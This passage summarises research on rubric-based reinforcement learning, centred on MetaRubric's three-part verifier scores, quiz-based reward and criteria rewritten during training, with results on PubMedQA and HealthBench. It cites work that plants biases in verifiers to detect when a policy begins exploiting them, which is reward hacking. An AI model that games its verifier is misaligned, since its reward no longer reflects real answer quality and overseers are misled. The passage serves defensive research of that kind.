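Other researchers work on the rubric or the verifier before training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the criteria. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a verifier to see when a policy starts to exploit them. OpenAI similarly planted bugs to see whether a critic caught them.

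MetaRubric changes both the verdicts and the criteria. The verifier gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so a confident "yes" can't make up for missing content. A small model also takes a multiple-choice quiz using only the answer, and the policy gets a higher reward if the quiz shows that the answer contains the relevant facts. Between stages of training, a language model rewrites vague criteria based on the policy's responses to them. Fan and Yoon accept a rewrite only if it brings verdicts closer to those of a reference panel and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed.

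MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts with known answers, by 6.0 to 20.4 points compared with GRPO and a fixed rubric. But newer training algorithms without MetaRubric's changes came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of it, and each result comes from a single run. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score on the hardest HealthBench questions by 1.22 points, while freezing the criteria and their weights lowered it by 3.17.

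Fan and Yoon also trained a new model using only the finished rubric. It scored 9.04 on those HealthBench questions, compared with 8.83 for the untrained model and 13.02 for the model trained while the rubric was changing. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions helped because they addressed the mistakes the model was making at the time. If so, a developer would have to keep rewriting the rubric for each new model.
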